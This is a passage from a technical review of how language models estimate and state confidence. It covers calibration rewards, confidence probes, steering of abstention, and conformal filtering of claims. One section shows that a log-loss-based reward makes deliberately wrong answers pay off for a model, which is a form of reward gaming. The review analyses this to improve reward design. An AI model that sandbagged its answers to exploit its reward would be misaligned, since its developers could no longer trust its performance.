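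They suggest moving the answer into the user's message before asking, which cut ECE by 0.10, 0.18 and 0.26. This change is easy to make, but the test overstates its benefit. The models rated all four options of every question, so three quarters of the rated answers were wrong, and anything that lowers confidence in all answers reduces ECE on such a set. The fall in ECE almost equals the fall in mean confidence for percentages and phrases. The same shift could leave a model underconfident in its own answers if most of them are right.

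A model that states its confidence inaccurately may still have the information to state it better. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models encode a well-calibrated estimate of their accuracy along one direction in their activations, and their stated confidence along a nearly orthogonal one. If so, training might teach models to base their stated confidence on that estimate.

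### Why rewarding correctness encourages confident guessing

Developers now use reinforcement learning to train many models to reason step by step before answering. The model writes several responses to each question, a program gives each a reward, and an update makes the responses with higher rewards more likely. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else.

If a model's best guess has a 10% chance of being right, guessing scores 0.1 on average and "I don't know" scores 0, so training favours guessing however weak the guess is. The reward also ignores any confidence written beside the answer. A guess gets the same score whether it is marked "100%" or "10%", so training does not correct overconfidence from earlier tuning.

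### The RLCR reward

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a penalty for inaccurate confidence. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), has the model write its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong, and a confidence q from 0 to 1. The reward is

R = 1[correct] − (q − 1[correct])²

where 1[correct] is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The subtracted term is the Brier score of a single answer. A right answer earns 1 at full confidence and 0 at zero confidence, while a wrong answer earns 0 at zero confidence and −1 at full confidence.

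Their theorem shows that, for any given answer, the expected reward is highest when the confidence q equals the probability p that the answer is right. It also shows that, among answers whose confidence is accurate in this sense, the expected reward is highest for the answer most likely to be right.

Both parts follow from a few lines of algebra. The answer is right with probability p, so

E[R] = p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

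The last term is zero only when q = p, which establishes the calibration part. That leaves p², which increases with p, so a more probable answer always earns more.

The correctness term is essential. With the Brier penalty alone, a model could earn the maximum of 0 by giving an answer sure to be wrong and marking it 0%. The choice of penalty matters too. Log loss is also a proper scoring rule, and replacing the Brier term with it gives 1 + log q for a right answer and log(1 − q) for a wrong one. At q = p the expected reward is

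E[R] = p + p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p)

| Chance that the answer is right | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward with the Brier term | 0 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 1 |
| Expected reward with log loss | 0 | −0.31 | −0.19 | 0.19 | 1 |

Suppose a model's reward is 1 point for a correct answer, minus the log loss of its stated confidence. An answer with a 50% chance of being right, marked 50%, scores −0.19 on average, which is less than the 0 for an answer that is certain to be wrong and marked 0%. The model therefore gets a higher expected reward by answering wrongly on purpose whenever its best available answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right.

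Damani and colleagues give the general condition. Let S(p, 1) and S(p, 0) be the penalties for stating p when the answer is right and when it is wrong, and let λ be the weight on the correctness reward. The incentive to be right survives if

S(p, 1) − S(p, 0) ≤ λ for every p

For the Brier score, the left side is (1 − p)² − p² = 1 − 2p, which never exceeds 1, so λ = 1 is enough. For log loss, it is log((1 − p)/p), which grows without limit as p approaches 0, so no value of λ is enough. The problem is limited in practice, because with λ = 5 a deliberately wrong answer is advantageous only when the best answer has less than about a 2% chance of being correct.

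Because RLCR's expected reward is p² when the stated confidence is accurate, it gives a weaker push to improve on hard questions. Raising the chance of a right answer from 0.1 to 0.2 adds only 0.03 to the expected reward, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.17. A correctness-only reward would add 0.1 in both cases. RLCR also doesn't teach abstention, because a guess with a 10% chance of being right and an accurate stated confidence still earns 0.01 on average, while abstaining earns nothing. The model therefore keeps guessing, but it should state low confidence when it does.

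### What RLCR training achieved

In their main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model with 7 billion parameters, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, each of which requires facts from two paragraphs. They supplied eight paragraphs with each training question, after removing neither, one or both of the two needed to answer it, so that the evidence was sometimes insufficient. They then tested the model on HotpotQA questions with both paragraphs present and on six other datasets covering trivia, science, common sense and mathematics.

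| | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Other six: accuracy | Other six: ECE | Other six: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness reward only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness reward plus separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

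The main result is the fall in ECE from 0.37 to 0.03, but ordinary training is a very weak baseline. Its ECE of 0.37 is exactly the gap between 63% accuracy and 100% confidence, and its AUROC is 0.5, so that model was stating very close to 100% confidence for every answer. The classifier, a second copy of the base model fine-tuned to predict whether answers are right, is a stronger baseline. RLCR beat it narrowly on HotpotQA and by more on the other six datasets, where RLCR was much better at ranking right answers above wrong ones. RLCR also needs only one model. Even so, its ECE of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions is poor, and the RLCR model sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers to one question.

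Most of the benefit came from the reward, not the written analysis. When the RLCR model skipped the analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA rose only to 0.09, and its responses shrank from 249 tokens to 113. Adding the analysis to the model with ordinary training lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

Four other teams have since run RLCR as a baseline for their own methods, which gives some idea of how well the result holds up. They are Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*; Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*; Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*; and Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*. In each comparison below, the test questions resemble the training questions, and the arrow goes from the result with the correctness-only reward to the result with RLCR.

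| Team | Model and task | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 72.9% → 72.7% | 0.26 → 0.10 |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 56.9% → 54.8% | 0.40 → 0.22 |
| Lee and Lee | Llama-8B, mathematics | 59.5% → 52.1% | 0.35 → 0.29 |
| Fan and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 70.6% → 68.2% | 0.20 → 0.16 |
| Fan and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, code | 58.1% → 55.3% | 0.18 → 0.08 |
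| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 64.2% → 65.3% | 0.32 → 0.14 |
| Finlay and colleagues | 30-billion-parameter model, mathematics | 83.3% → 82.6% | 0.16 → 0.03 |

Calibration improved in every case, though by very different amounts. Accuracy usually fell slightly, and in one case by more than 7 points. The theorem doesn't rule out these losses, because it describes which outputs receive the highest reward, not whether training leads the model to produce them. The weaker training signal on hard questions may partly explain the losses.

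Lee and Lee try to recover the accuracy by having the model also state a confidence r in its reasoning. They add to the RLCR reward a penalty of (q − r)² when the answer is right and r² when it is wrong, each with its own weight. For Llama-8B this raised accuracy from 52.1% to 56.7% and cut ECE from 0.29 to 0.25. However, the penalty breaks the calibration half of the theorem, because the confidence that maximises the reward is no longer the true probability of being right. With both weights at 1, the best q for an answer with a 50% chance of being right is 0.4. This may be harmless or even useful while models tend to be overconfident.

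### Stated numbers cluster on a few values

Models tend to give the same few confidence scores. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) found this on long scientific questions, where instruction-tuned models mostly gave high scores that did not correlate with accuracy. Fan and colleagues found that this repetition persists after RLCR. Their RLCR model allowed only 15 distinct abstention thresholds on mathematics problems and 12 on code.

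They also object to sampling the number as text at all. A sampled number varies from one draw to the next, and under the Brier score this variance adds directly to the expected loss. Training also uses only the reward for the number drawn and cannot calculate what reward a slightly higher or lower number would have received.

Their replacement, CREDO, reserves two tokens, H and L, and reads their relative probability at the end of the response:

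c = p(H) / (p(H) + p(L))

This value varies smoothly with the model's weights, so training can push it directly towards a target by minimising a squared error. The idea is close to P(True) with training added. *ConfTuner* (2025) had already avoided sampling similarly, by applying a proper scoring rule to the probabilities a model gives to all possible confidence tokens.

CREDO had 372 usable thresholds on mathematics and 932 on code. When each model answered the 80% of mathematics problems on which it was most confident, CREDO was right on 96.2% and RLCR on 91.0%. Part of that gap comes from better answers, since CREDO also gives extra weight in training to responses whose outcome was far from the stated confidence.

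Clustering itself seems to explain only a little of the difference. Fan and colleagues also replaced the RLCR model's sampled number with a probability-weighted average of the digits it might have written. On mathematics, this raised AUROC only from 0.83 to 0.85 and left ECE about the same. The way CREDO trains the number must therefore matter more than how fine-grained the number is. Averaging requires access to token probabilities, which stated confidence was supposed to make unnecessary.

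Wang and colleagues also have the model write its confidence as a number, but they trace the problem to the numbers it writes before training. They sampled ten responses per question from three models before any confidence training, and fewer than 5% of the responses stated a confidence below 0.5, even though many answers were wrong. Reinforcement learning can only reward numbers that the model writes. They prove that the push towards or away from a number is at most proportional to how often the model writes it, so training hardly changes the frequency of a "30%" that appears once in a thousand responses. RLCR can then lower ECE by moving the model between a few high values without teaching it to tell right answers from wrong ones. In their run on Qwen3-8B, ECE fell during training but AUROC did not improve.

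Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised training before the reinforcement learning. The model answers each question 50 times, and each response gets a target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and the response's correctness (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 20 of the 50 answers are right, the right ones get 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.7 and the wrong ones get 0.2, so the average target is still 0.4. The training set contains equally many responses for each target value, so the model trains on low values as often as high ones. The model learns to state its confidence from all the responses but learns reasoning only from the right ones.

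Starting RLCR from this point cut ECE from 0.14 to 0.09 on eight mathematics benchmarks and from 0.31 to 0.18 on eight non-mathematical ones, with slightly higher accuracy. The same starting point also improved ECE and AUROC for the four other confidence-training methods tested. On the non-mathematical benchmarks, CalibSFT without reinforcement learning lowered ECE but worsened AUROC, from 0.66 to 0.61.

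### Confidence before and after reasoning

CalibSFT and CREDO both use a mixed target for the model's stated confidence. Finlay and colleagues argue that the right target depends on when the model states its confidence. Before reasoning, the model has only the question, so its confidence should match the share of its attempts that succeed. After reasoning, it has a particular answer, so its confidence should predict whether that answer is right.

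Their method, CALIBER, asks for both. The reward for a response is

R = 1[correct] + 1[valid format] + (1 − (p_pre − s)²) + (1 − (p_post − 1[correct])²)

where s is the success rate over all the responses to the same question. Since s is the same for all of them, the p_pre term varies little within a group, and the correctness terms drown it out. Early in training, p_pre collapsed to a handful of values and never recovered. Finlay and colleagues therefore trained p_pre alone at first, for 400 of the 500 steps in a 7-billion-parameter model and 100 in the 30-billion one.

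The mismatch they want to avoid would mainly harm p_post. Training p_post on the success rate would teach the model to give the same confidence to right and wrong answers to the same question. Training p_pre on individual correctness would be noisier, but the ideal value would still be the success rate, because the Brier score rewards stating the true probability given the context so far.

On mathematics problems like those in training, CALIBER's final confidence had an ECE of 0.028 for the smaller model and 0.022 for the larger one, compared with 0.092 and 0.029 for RLCR. Finlay and colleagues picked each method's best checkpoint using the same test questions, which makes all these figures look better than they should. Swapping the two targets made little difference to the smaller model (0.024) but raised the larger model's ECE to 0.087. On unfamiliar datasets, the matched targets gave a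 lower ECE than the swapped ones at both sizes.

In the same tests, a 30-billion-parameter model that stated its confidence only before reasoning behaved like the hypothetical Model A. It had learned to state roughly its average accuracy every time, so its ECE was excellent, at 0.023, but its AUROC was 0.508.

### Whether hedging words track the model's own confidence

People more often express doubt with words like "probably" than with percentages. Tian and colleagues tested two ways of converting such phrases from GPT-3.5 into numbers. On science questions, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.166 when they used the meanings that 123 people gave in a survey, and 0.064 when they used the accuracy that each phrase had on other questions from the same dataset. A model may therefore use "likely" differently from people and still be informative, as long as it uses the word consistently.

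*Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) tested how consistently 13 models use uncertainty markers across 11 datasets. For each sentence a model wrote, Liu and Cohan sampled more responses to the same question and took the share that did not contradict the sentence as the model's confidence in it. For each model and dataset, they then measured the confidence behind a marker such as "I think" by averaging over all the sentences that contain it.

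These averages were fairly stable within a dataset. When they were used to predict the confidence behind new sentences from the same dataset, the error was 0.08 to 0.16, depending on the model. Across datasets, the error grew to between 0.12 and 0.29, and for GPT-5 it rose from 0.11 to 0.26. The confidence behind a given hedge also tended to be higher on datasets where the model was more accurate, so "probably" tends to reflect higher confidence on easy material than on hard material. A table that converts hedges to confidence levels will therefore be less accurate on subjects other than the one it was fitted on.

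Different hedges also had similar values, with a spread within each dataset of only 8% to 29% of their mean. Their order looked more consistent across datasets, with a rank correlation of at least 0.68 in most models. But much of that consistency came from sentences with no hedge, which Liu and Cohan had counted as a separate category. Without that category, the correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, so in such models the presence of a hedge is more informative than its wording.

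This test measures confidence by agreement between samples, so a mistake that the model repeats every time without hedging would count as faithful. Training on correctness addresses this more directly, but words still express confidence only coarsely. When Wang and colleagues combined CalibSFT with RLCR and let the model say only "low", "medium" or "high", the ECE on mathematics was 0.16, compared with 0.09 when it gave probabilities with two decimals.

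## Confidence read from the model's internal activations

A model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, may hold information about the answer that is missing from its token probabilities and stated confidence. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict from these activations whether the answer is right. Once trained, it takes almost no compute to run. But developers can only build one for a model whose internals they can read, which excludes most commercial services.

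### Building a probe

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers (3,584 of them in Qwen2-7B) and passes the lists through a stack of layers (28 in that model). These numbers are the model's activations. Each layer adds two updates to a token's list. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network processes each token separately and supplies much of the stored knowledge. Writing h_l for the list after layer l,

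h_l = h_(l−1) + attention update + feed-forward update

After the last layer, the model converts the list into logits and then into probabilities for the next token.

Building a probe takes five steps:

1. Collect answers to a few hundred or a few thousand questions.
2. Label each answer right or wrong.
3. Run the model over each question and answer, and record the activations h at one layer and one token, often the last token of the answer.
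4. Fit a logistic regression, which gives each activation a weight in w and adds a constant b:

 p(correct | h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

5. Choose a threshold for abstention on questions that played no part in the fitting.

If w · h + b is 0, the confidence is 0.5, and if it is 2, the confidence is 0.88.

The best layer to read from is usually near the middle. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, found it between 46% and 75% of the way through the network in eight models of 1 to 14 billion parameters, but in three small GPT-2 models it was the last layer.

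A probe can memorise its training set because it has thousands of weights to fit. *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) fitted one to 15,090 labelled responses and got an AUROC of 0.9995 on those responses but only 0.80 on new ones. Compressing the activations to 512 numbers before fitting raised the AUROC on new responses to 0.89. A stronger penalty on large weights worked about as well.

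An even simpler rule can match logistic regression. Cho and colleagues compressed the activations to a few dimensions, averaged them separately over right and wrong answers, and scored each new answer by which average its activations were closer to. On Qwen2-7B, this method reached an AUROC of 0.78 with 25 labelled answers and 0.91 with 400, so a probe for one narrow kind of question does not need many labels.

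### Three targets

The same classifier can predict different things depending on its labels.

| Target | Labels for training | Whose activations |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Right or wrong, for each answer | Usually the answering model's |
| Semantic entropy | None, but about ten sampled answers per training question | The answering model's |
| Support by a source | Whether the response says anything its source does not support | Any model that can read both texts |

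Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) introduced the second kind in *Semantic Entropy Probes*. They sampled ten answers to each training question, computed semantic entropy, and split the questions into "high" and "low" at the threshold that made the values within each group most similar. They then trained a logistic regression to predict the group from the activations. Because only training requires sampling, the probe needs a single pass through the model in use. It can even use the activations at the last token of the question, before the model has written anything.

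Kossen and colleagues argue that semantic entropy is a property of the model itself, so activations should encode it more directly than they encode truth, which depends on the outside world. In their tests, probes trained to predict semantic entropy performed better on unfamiliar tasks than correctness probes, though they did not match sampling methods, which need much more computation. Like semantic entropy itself, the probes miss errors that the model repeats every time.

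On familiar tasks, probes trained on correctness labels seem to do better than semantic entropy probes. *ICR Probe* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and four datasets. Averaged over the 12 combinations of model and dataset, AUROC was 0.76 for the correctness probe, 0.69 for the semantic entropy probe and 0.68 for length-normalised predictive entropy, which needs no training.

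### What a probe learns from labelled misconceptions

Cho and colleagues found that probes distinguished right from wrong answers much better than semantic entropy did on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The probes had AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.92, compared with 0.58 for semantic entropy. Semantic entropy was close to zero for both right and wrong answers because models repeat popular misconceptions consistently. In these tests, each model read the questions with right and wrong answers supplied by the dataset, and no question appeared in both the training set and the test set.

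This advantage is specific to misconceptions. On TruthfulQA, P(True) for Qwen2-7B had an AUROC of 0.48, compared with 0.93 for the rule based on two averages. On three ordinary datasets, P(True) scored 0.93 to 0.95 and the rule scored 0.91 to 0.97.

The comparison with semantic entropy is also uneven. The probes were trained on labelled TruthfulQA answers, while semantic entropy used no labels. The probes scored answers from the dataset, whereas semantic entropy was computed from five answers sampled from the model. The experiment therefore did not test the probes on the model's own answers, which a system in use has to judge.

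The probe may have learned what wrong answers in TruthfulQA tend to look like, so its score doesn't establish that the model represents the misconceptions as false. Cho and colleagues ruled out some versions of this explanation. A probe given only the answer's length scored 0.54, and the full probe still scored 0.93 on paraphrases of answers to unseen questions. But a paraphrased myth keeps its content, which the probe could recognise.

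Two of their other results suggest that such cues play some part. GPT-2, with only 124 million parameters, had an AUROC of 0.77 on TruthfulQA but only 0.63 on science questions and 0.61 on common-sense questions. A model that small is unlikely to have learned more about popular misconceptions than about basic science. When they broke GPT-2's activations down into simpler features, those most associated with right answers responded to names, numbers and specific facts, while those most associated with wrong answers responded to hedging and abstract concepts. Each feature explained less than 6% of the variation, so this second result is only weak evidence. Larger models did as well on the science questions as on TruthfulQA, which makes a stronger case that their results reflect real knowledge.

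Cho and colleagues also pushed Qwen2-7B's activations along the probe's direction. The model's error rate was 0.61 at one extreme and 0.52 at the other, while random directions had almost no effect, so the probe's direction does influence what the model writes. But the test questions again came from TruthfulQA, where making answers sound less like myths would also reduce errors.

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) is more pessimistic about activations in general. It concludes that they mainly reflect whether a model is recalling stored knowledge, and that false answers are hard to detect when they come from the same recall process as true ones. One such error might be naming the city where a painter worked as their birthplace. These errors are more common on popular topics. A probe could still catch them if its training labels covered that kind of mistake, which may partly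 explain the good results on TruthfulQA.

### Where in the network the information lies

*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli et al., 2026) compares four points at which a method can measure uncertainty: the separate updates from attention and feed-forward networks, the activations, the token probabilities, and the meanings of sampled answers. Each of the last three is computed from the one before it in a way that loses information. Summing the updates hides which component contributed what, softmax removes the overall level of the logits, and grouping answers by meaning removes their wording.

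Activations can contain information that is lost when the model computes its output probabilities, and a score based only on those probabilities cannot recover it. The proof by Tomov and colleagues that output probabilities cannot separate ignorance from ambiguity therefore does not apply to activations. Experiments are needed to determine whether the lost information helps predict errors.

Liang and colleagues trained a series of classifiers to predict correctness, each using the previous classifier's features plus some new ones. The table shows AUROC for two models on two sets of factual questions.

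| Features | TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-7B | TriviaQA, Llama 3.1 8B | PopQA, Qwen2.5-7B | PopQA, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meanings of the answer and 20 samples | 0.871 | 0.882 | 0.922 | 0.893 |
| Adding token probabilities | 0.884 | 0.894 | 0.929 | 0.899 |
| Adding activations | 0.908 | 0.899 | 0.965 | 0.907 |
| Adding separate updates | 0.910 | 0.900 | 0.960 | 0.913 |

Adding activations to 20 sampled answers raised the score by 0.02 to 0.04 for Qwen and by less than 0.01 for Llama. The gain for Qwen was largest on errors made with high confidence, where help is most needed. We can infer little from these gains about how well a probe would do alone, and it could still be the better choice when generating 20 answers is impractical.

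The last row suggests that looking at the updates separately gains little, but Zhang and colleagues are more optimistic. At each layer, their method compares the earlier tokens that attention focuses on with the tokens whose activations the update most resembles. A mismatch suggests that the feed-forward network contributed most of the update. The comparison gives one score per layer, and a small neural network turns these scores into a probability. The method averaged an AUROC of 0.79 across their 12 pairings, compared with 0.76 for the ordinary correctness probe, and beat that probe in ten of them. It uses far fewer inputs than a probe on the full activations, which may account for some of the gain.

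### Whether models act on their confidence

A probe can find information that the model never uses. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026), Kumaran, Daw and colleagues tested whether a model's confidence affects its decision to answer. They gave four models 1,000 factual questions with four options each and measured the models' confidence. Then they asked the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain.

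GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. Its token confidence from the first round predicted abstention about ten times as strongly as question difficulty, topic or the availability of relevant Wikipedia text. But its accuracy rose only from 63.7% on all questions in the first round to 69.1% on those it chose to answer in the second. Its token confidence had an AUROC of 0.90, so rejecting the same number of answers, starting with the least confident, should have removed most of the errors.

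To test for causation, Kumaran and colleagues changed the activations of Gemma 3 27B. They calculated the difference between the average activations for 25 high-confidence answers and those for 25 low-confidence ones, all correct. Without any change, the model's abstention rate was 28.2%. Adding the difference while the model processed new questions cut the rate to as little as 7.0%, and subtracting it raised the rate to as much as 66.5%.

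The experiment establishes that adding or subtracting this direction changes how often Gemma abstains, but it is less clear that the direction represents confidence. Kumaran and colleagues selected the high- and low-confidence answers by the gap between the model's confidence in its best answer and its confidence in the abstention option. The direction must therefore partly represent a tendency to abstain, and it could have this effect even if the model had no separate estimate of how likely its answer was to be right.

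The statistical analysis attributes 67% of the effect to shifts in confidence and 26% to a changed decision rule, but it has the same weakness. Its measure of confidence includes the probability of the abstention option, and the model abstains when that option is the most probable, so the supposed cause is almost the same as the outcome. A direction taken from prompts without an abstention option would give a cleaner test.

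Confidence in this experiment was also only weakly related to correctness. A linear probe on Gemma's activations just before the answer explained 58% of the variation in token confidence, but it separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.59, compared with 0.62 for token confidence itself. The probe's score is far below the figures for TruthfulQA. Possible reasons are that the questions were hard, the answers were the model's own, and the probe read the activations before the model had chosen an answer. In all four models, adding stated confidence to token confidence improved predictions of abstention, even though stated confidence was worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones.

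Abstention also depended heavily on the prompt and the model. Gemma rarely abstained below a stated confidence threshold until Kumaran and colleagues reworded the instruction. They excluded Llama 3.1 70B from the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of questions. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* that several leading models almost never abstained, even when heavy penalties for errors made frequent abstention the best strategy. A developer who needs reliable abstention should therefore apply a threshold outside the model.

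### Probing a second model

A probe can use the activations of a different model from the one that wrote the answer. Rathmayr and colleagues give the source passages, the question and the finished response to a separate open-weight model, the "observer", which processes them in one pass without generating text. They average its middle-layer activations over the tokens of the response, and a logistic regression converts the average into the probability that the response contains something the passages do not support. The method needs only text from the writing model, so it also works with commercial services.

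Rathmayr and colleagues trained the probes on RAGTruth, a dataset in which people marked unsupported statements in responses from six models. On 2,700 test responses, AUROC ranged from 0.879 with a 3-billion-parameter observer to 0.894 with a 14-billion-parameter one, and each check took 0.06 to 0.2 seconds. Asking the same observers directly whether the response contained unsupported statements gave an AUROC of 0.42 to 0.73. They tried one prompt, and better wording would probably narrow the gap.

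Leaving a writing model out of the training data lowered AUROC by at most about 0.02. But all six writing models date from 2023, and newer ones may make subtler mistakes. The pooled figures also overstate the method's performance, because some of the six made unsupported statements far more often than others, which makes the combined set easier to rank. Within a single model's responses, the 14-billion-parameter observer had an average AUROC of 0.857.

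The threshold is harder to transfer than the ranking. With a cutoff of 0.5, the F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of bad responses caught, was 0.76 overall. It fell to 0.40 on responses from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, only about a tenth of which contained unsupported statements. A developer would need some labelled responses from the current writing model to set a better cutoff.

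Even a perfect check of this kind would pass a response that repeats a false passage.

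## Prediction sets and claim filtering with a guaranteed error rate

Conformal prediction uses labelled answers to set a threshold on any uncertainty score, with a guaranteed long-run error rate. For multiple-choice questions, it gives a prediction set, which is a list of options that contains the right one in, say, 90% of cases. For longer text, a related method deletes doubtful claims so that the remaining text is fully correct in a chosen share of cases. Both guarantees hold even if the score is poor, but the lists are then too long or the texts too short to be useful.

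### Setting the threshold

The usual version, split conformal prediction, needs n labelled questions that played no part in training the model or the score. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe four steps. For an allowed error rate α:

1. Choose a score s(x, y) that is higher when answer y fits question x worse, such as one minus the model's probability for y.
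2. Compute the score of the correct answer to each of the n labelled questions.
3. Sort these scores and take the k-th smallest as the threshold q, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ and the brackets mean rounding up.
4. For a new question, keep every answer whose score is at or below q.

With 99 labelled questions and α = 0.1, k is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.7, the set contains every option with a probability of at least 0.3. For example, if a model gives four options probabilities of 0.55, 0.32, 0.10 and 0.03, their scores are 0.45, 0.68, 0.90 and 0.97, and the set contains the first two.

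When there are fewer than 9 labelled questions at α = 0.1, or fewer than 19 at α = 0.05, k is larger than n. No finite threshold can then guarantee the error rate, so the set has to contain every option.

### Why the guarantee holds

The proof uses the ranks of the scores. Let s_new be the unknown score of the correct answer to the new question, and assume that no two scores are equal (adding a little random noise ensures this).

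1. By the fourth step of the algorithm, the set contains the correct answer exactly when s_new ≤ q.
2. Since q is the k-th smallest labelled score, this happens exactly when s_new is among the k smallest of all n + 1 scores.
3. (Exchangeability enters here.) If reordering the n + 1 questions would not change their joint probability, s_new is equally likely to have any of the n + 1 ranks.
4. The probability that the set contains the correct answer is therefore k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α.

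Rounding up adds less than 1 to k, so the probability is also below 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). In the example it is exactly 90/100.

The proof does not assume that the model is accurate. If the scores were random noise, each option would have a 90% chance of being in the set, so the set for a four-option question would contain 3.6 options on average. The third line of the proof is the most likely to fail, because a change in the questions or the model can make high ranks more common among new cases.

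### Two scores for multiple-choice questions

The score in the example, one minus the option's probability, is called LAC (least ambiguous classifier). Angelopoulos and Bates note that it gives the smallest sets on average but tends to miss the right answer more often than the target error rate on hard groups of questions and less often on easy ones.

Adaptive prediction sets (APS) use a cumulative score. Sort the options from most to least probable, and add up their probabilities down to and including option y:

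s(x, y) = p(1st option) + p(2nd option) + … + p(y)

If the model's probabilities were exactly right, adding options until their total probability reached 90% would give 90% coverage on every question. The probabilities are rarely exact, so APS replaces the 90% with a threshold computed from labelled questions. In practice, the set also includes the option that takes the total past the threshold, so it is never empty.

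The table compares the two on three invented questions, with a threshold of 0.7 for LAC and 0.9 for APS.

| Probabilities of the four options | Options in LAC set | Options in APS set |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95, 0.03, 0.01, 0.01 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.55, 0.32, 0.10, 0.03 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.28, 0.26, 0.24, 0.22 | 0 | 4 |

On the last question, the model spreads its probability almost evenly over the four options, and LAC returns an empty set because none reaches 0.3. LAC's guarantee allows such misses because it holds only on average. APS returns all four options, which reflects the model's uncertainty better but is no more helpful. APS returns larger sets on hard questions only if the model spreads its probability across the options. If the model is confident in a wrong answer, both scores give small sets that omit the correct one.

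Scores need not come from token probabilities. In *Uncertainty-Aware Large Language Models*, Ashby, Nguyen and Luo reviewed 106 studies of conformal prediction for language models and found that methods without access to logits had smaller sets on average than methods with access, and coverage closer to the target. They had expected these methods to do worse. The difference in set size is more interesting than the difference in coverage, since any score should give roughly the right coverage when the assumptions hold. But the studies used different models and tasks, which could explain some of the difference in set size.

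### From sets of answers to filtered text

Nobody can list every possible paragraph, and a reader would have little use for a set of them. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, noticed that a single vague answer can do the job of a set. "Lincoln was born in Kentucky" is true for every birthplace in Kentucky, so it covers more possibilities than the name of a farm. Deleting claims from a response makes it vaguer in the same way. Their method, conformal factuality, works as follows:

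1. A language model splits each response into separate claims.
2. A scoring method gives each claim a number, here higher when the claim is more likely to be true. One of their scores counts how many of five further sampled responses contain the claim.
3. For each of n labelled responses, record V, the highest score of any false claim in it (minus infinity if it has none).
4. Sort the values of V and take the k-th smallest as the threshold, with k as before. From a new response, delete every claim that scores at or below it, and have a language model join the rest into a text.

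Suppose a response has true claims with scores of 5, 4 and 2 and a false claim with a score of 3. Its V is 3, and a threshold of 3 would delete the false claim and the true claim with a score of 2. The earlier proof also works with V in place of s. With probability at least 1 − α, the new response's V is at or below the threshold, in which case filtering removes every false claim. At α = 0.1, at least 90% of filtered responses should therefore contain no false claims, which is stricter than requiring 90% of claims to be true.

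Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4 with 50 hand-labelled prompts from each of three datasets. For short biographies, the share of fully correct responses rose from about 30% to 80% when the filter removed around half the claims. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the share rose by about 15 percentage points when the filter removed a quarter of the claims. The filter reduced one biography, a paragraph on the activist Zamfir Ralli-Arbore, to a nationality, an occupation, a region and two dates.

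Filtering suits biographies better than reasoning, where one step depends on another. In one example, GPT-4 got the middle term of i⁵ + i⁻²⁵ + i⁴⁵ wrong and answered 3i. The filter kept the correct steps for the other two terms, which do not answer the question on their own. A filter could also delete a step that a later one relies on. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) therefore requires the remaining claims to be coherent as well as factual, using a graph that shows which claims follow from others. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) objects that the true dependencies between claims may not be available in practice.

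The guarantee also depends on what the labels measure. If they record whether a passage supports each claim, the guarantee covers unsupported claims rather than false ones. If a language model assigned the labels, as in most of the larger experiments, the guarantee covers errors as judged by that model.

### Meeting the target by deleting nearly everything

A filter can meet any target error rate by removing every claim, because an empty response contains no false claims and so counts as correct.

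*Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026) applies filtering with a 95% target to the responses of a system in which a language model decides whether to search again before answering. The table gives averages over 100 random splits of the same 60 questions per dataset, with 30 for calibration and 30 for testing.

| Model and dataset | Responses with any claim left | Claims kept | Non-empty responses fully supported |
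|---|---|---|---|
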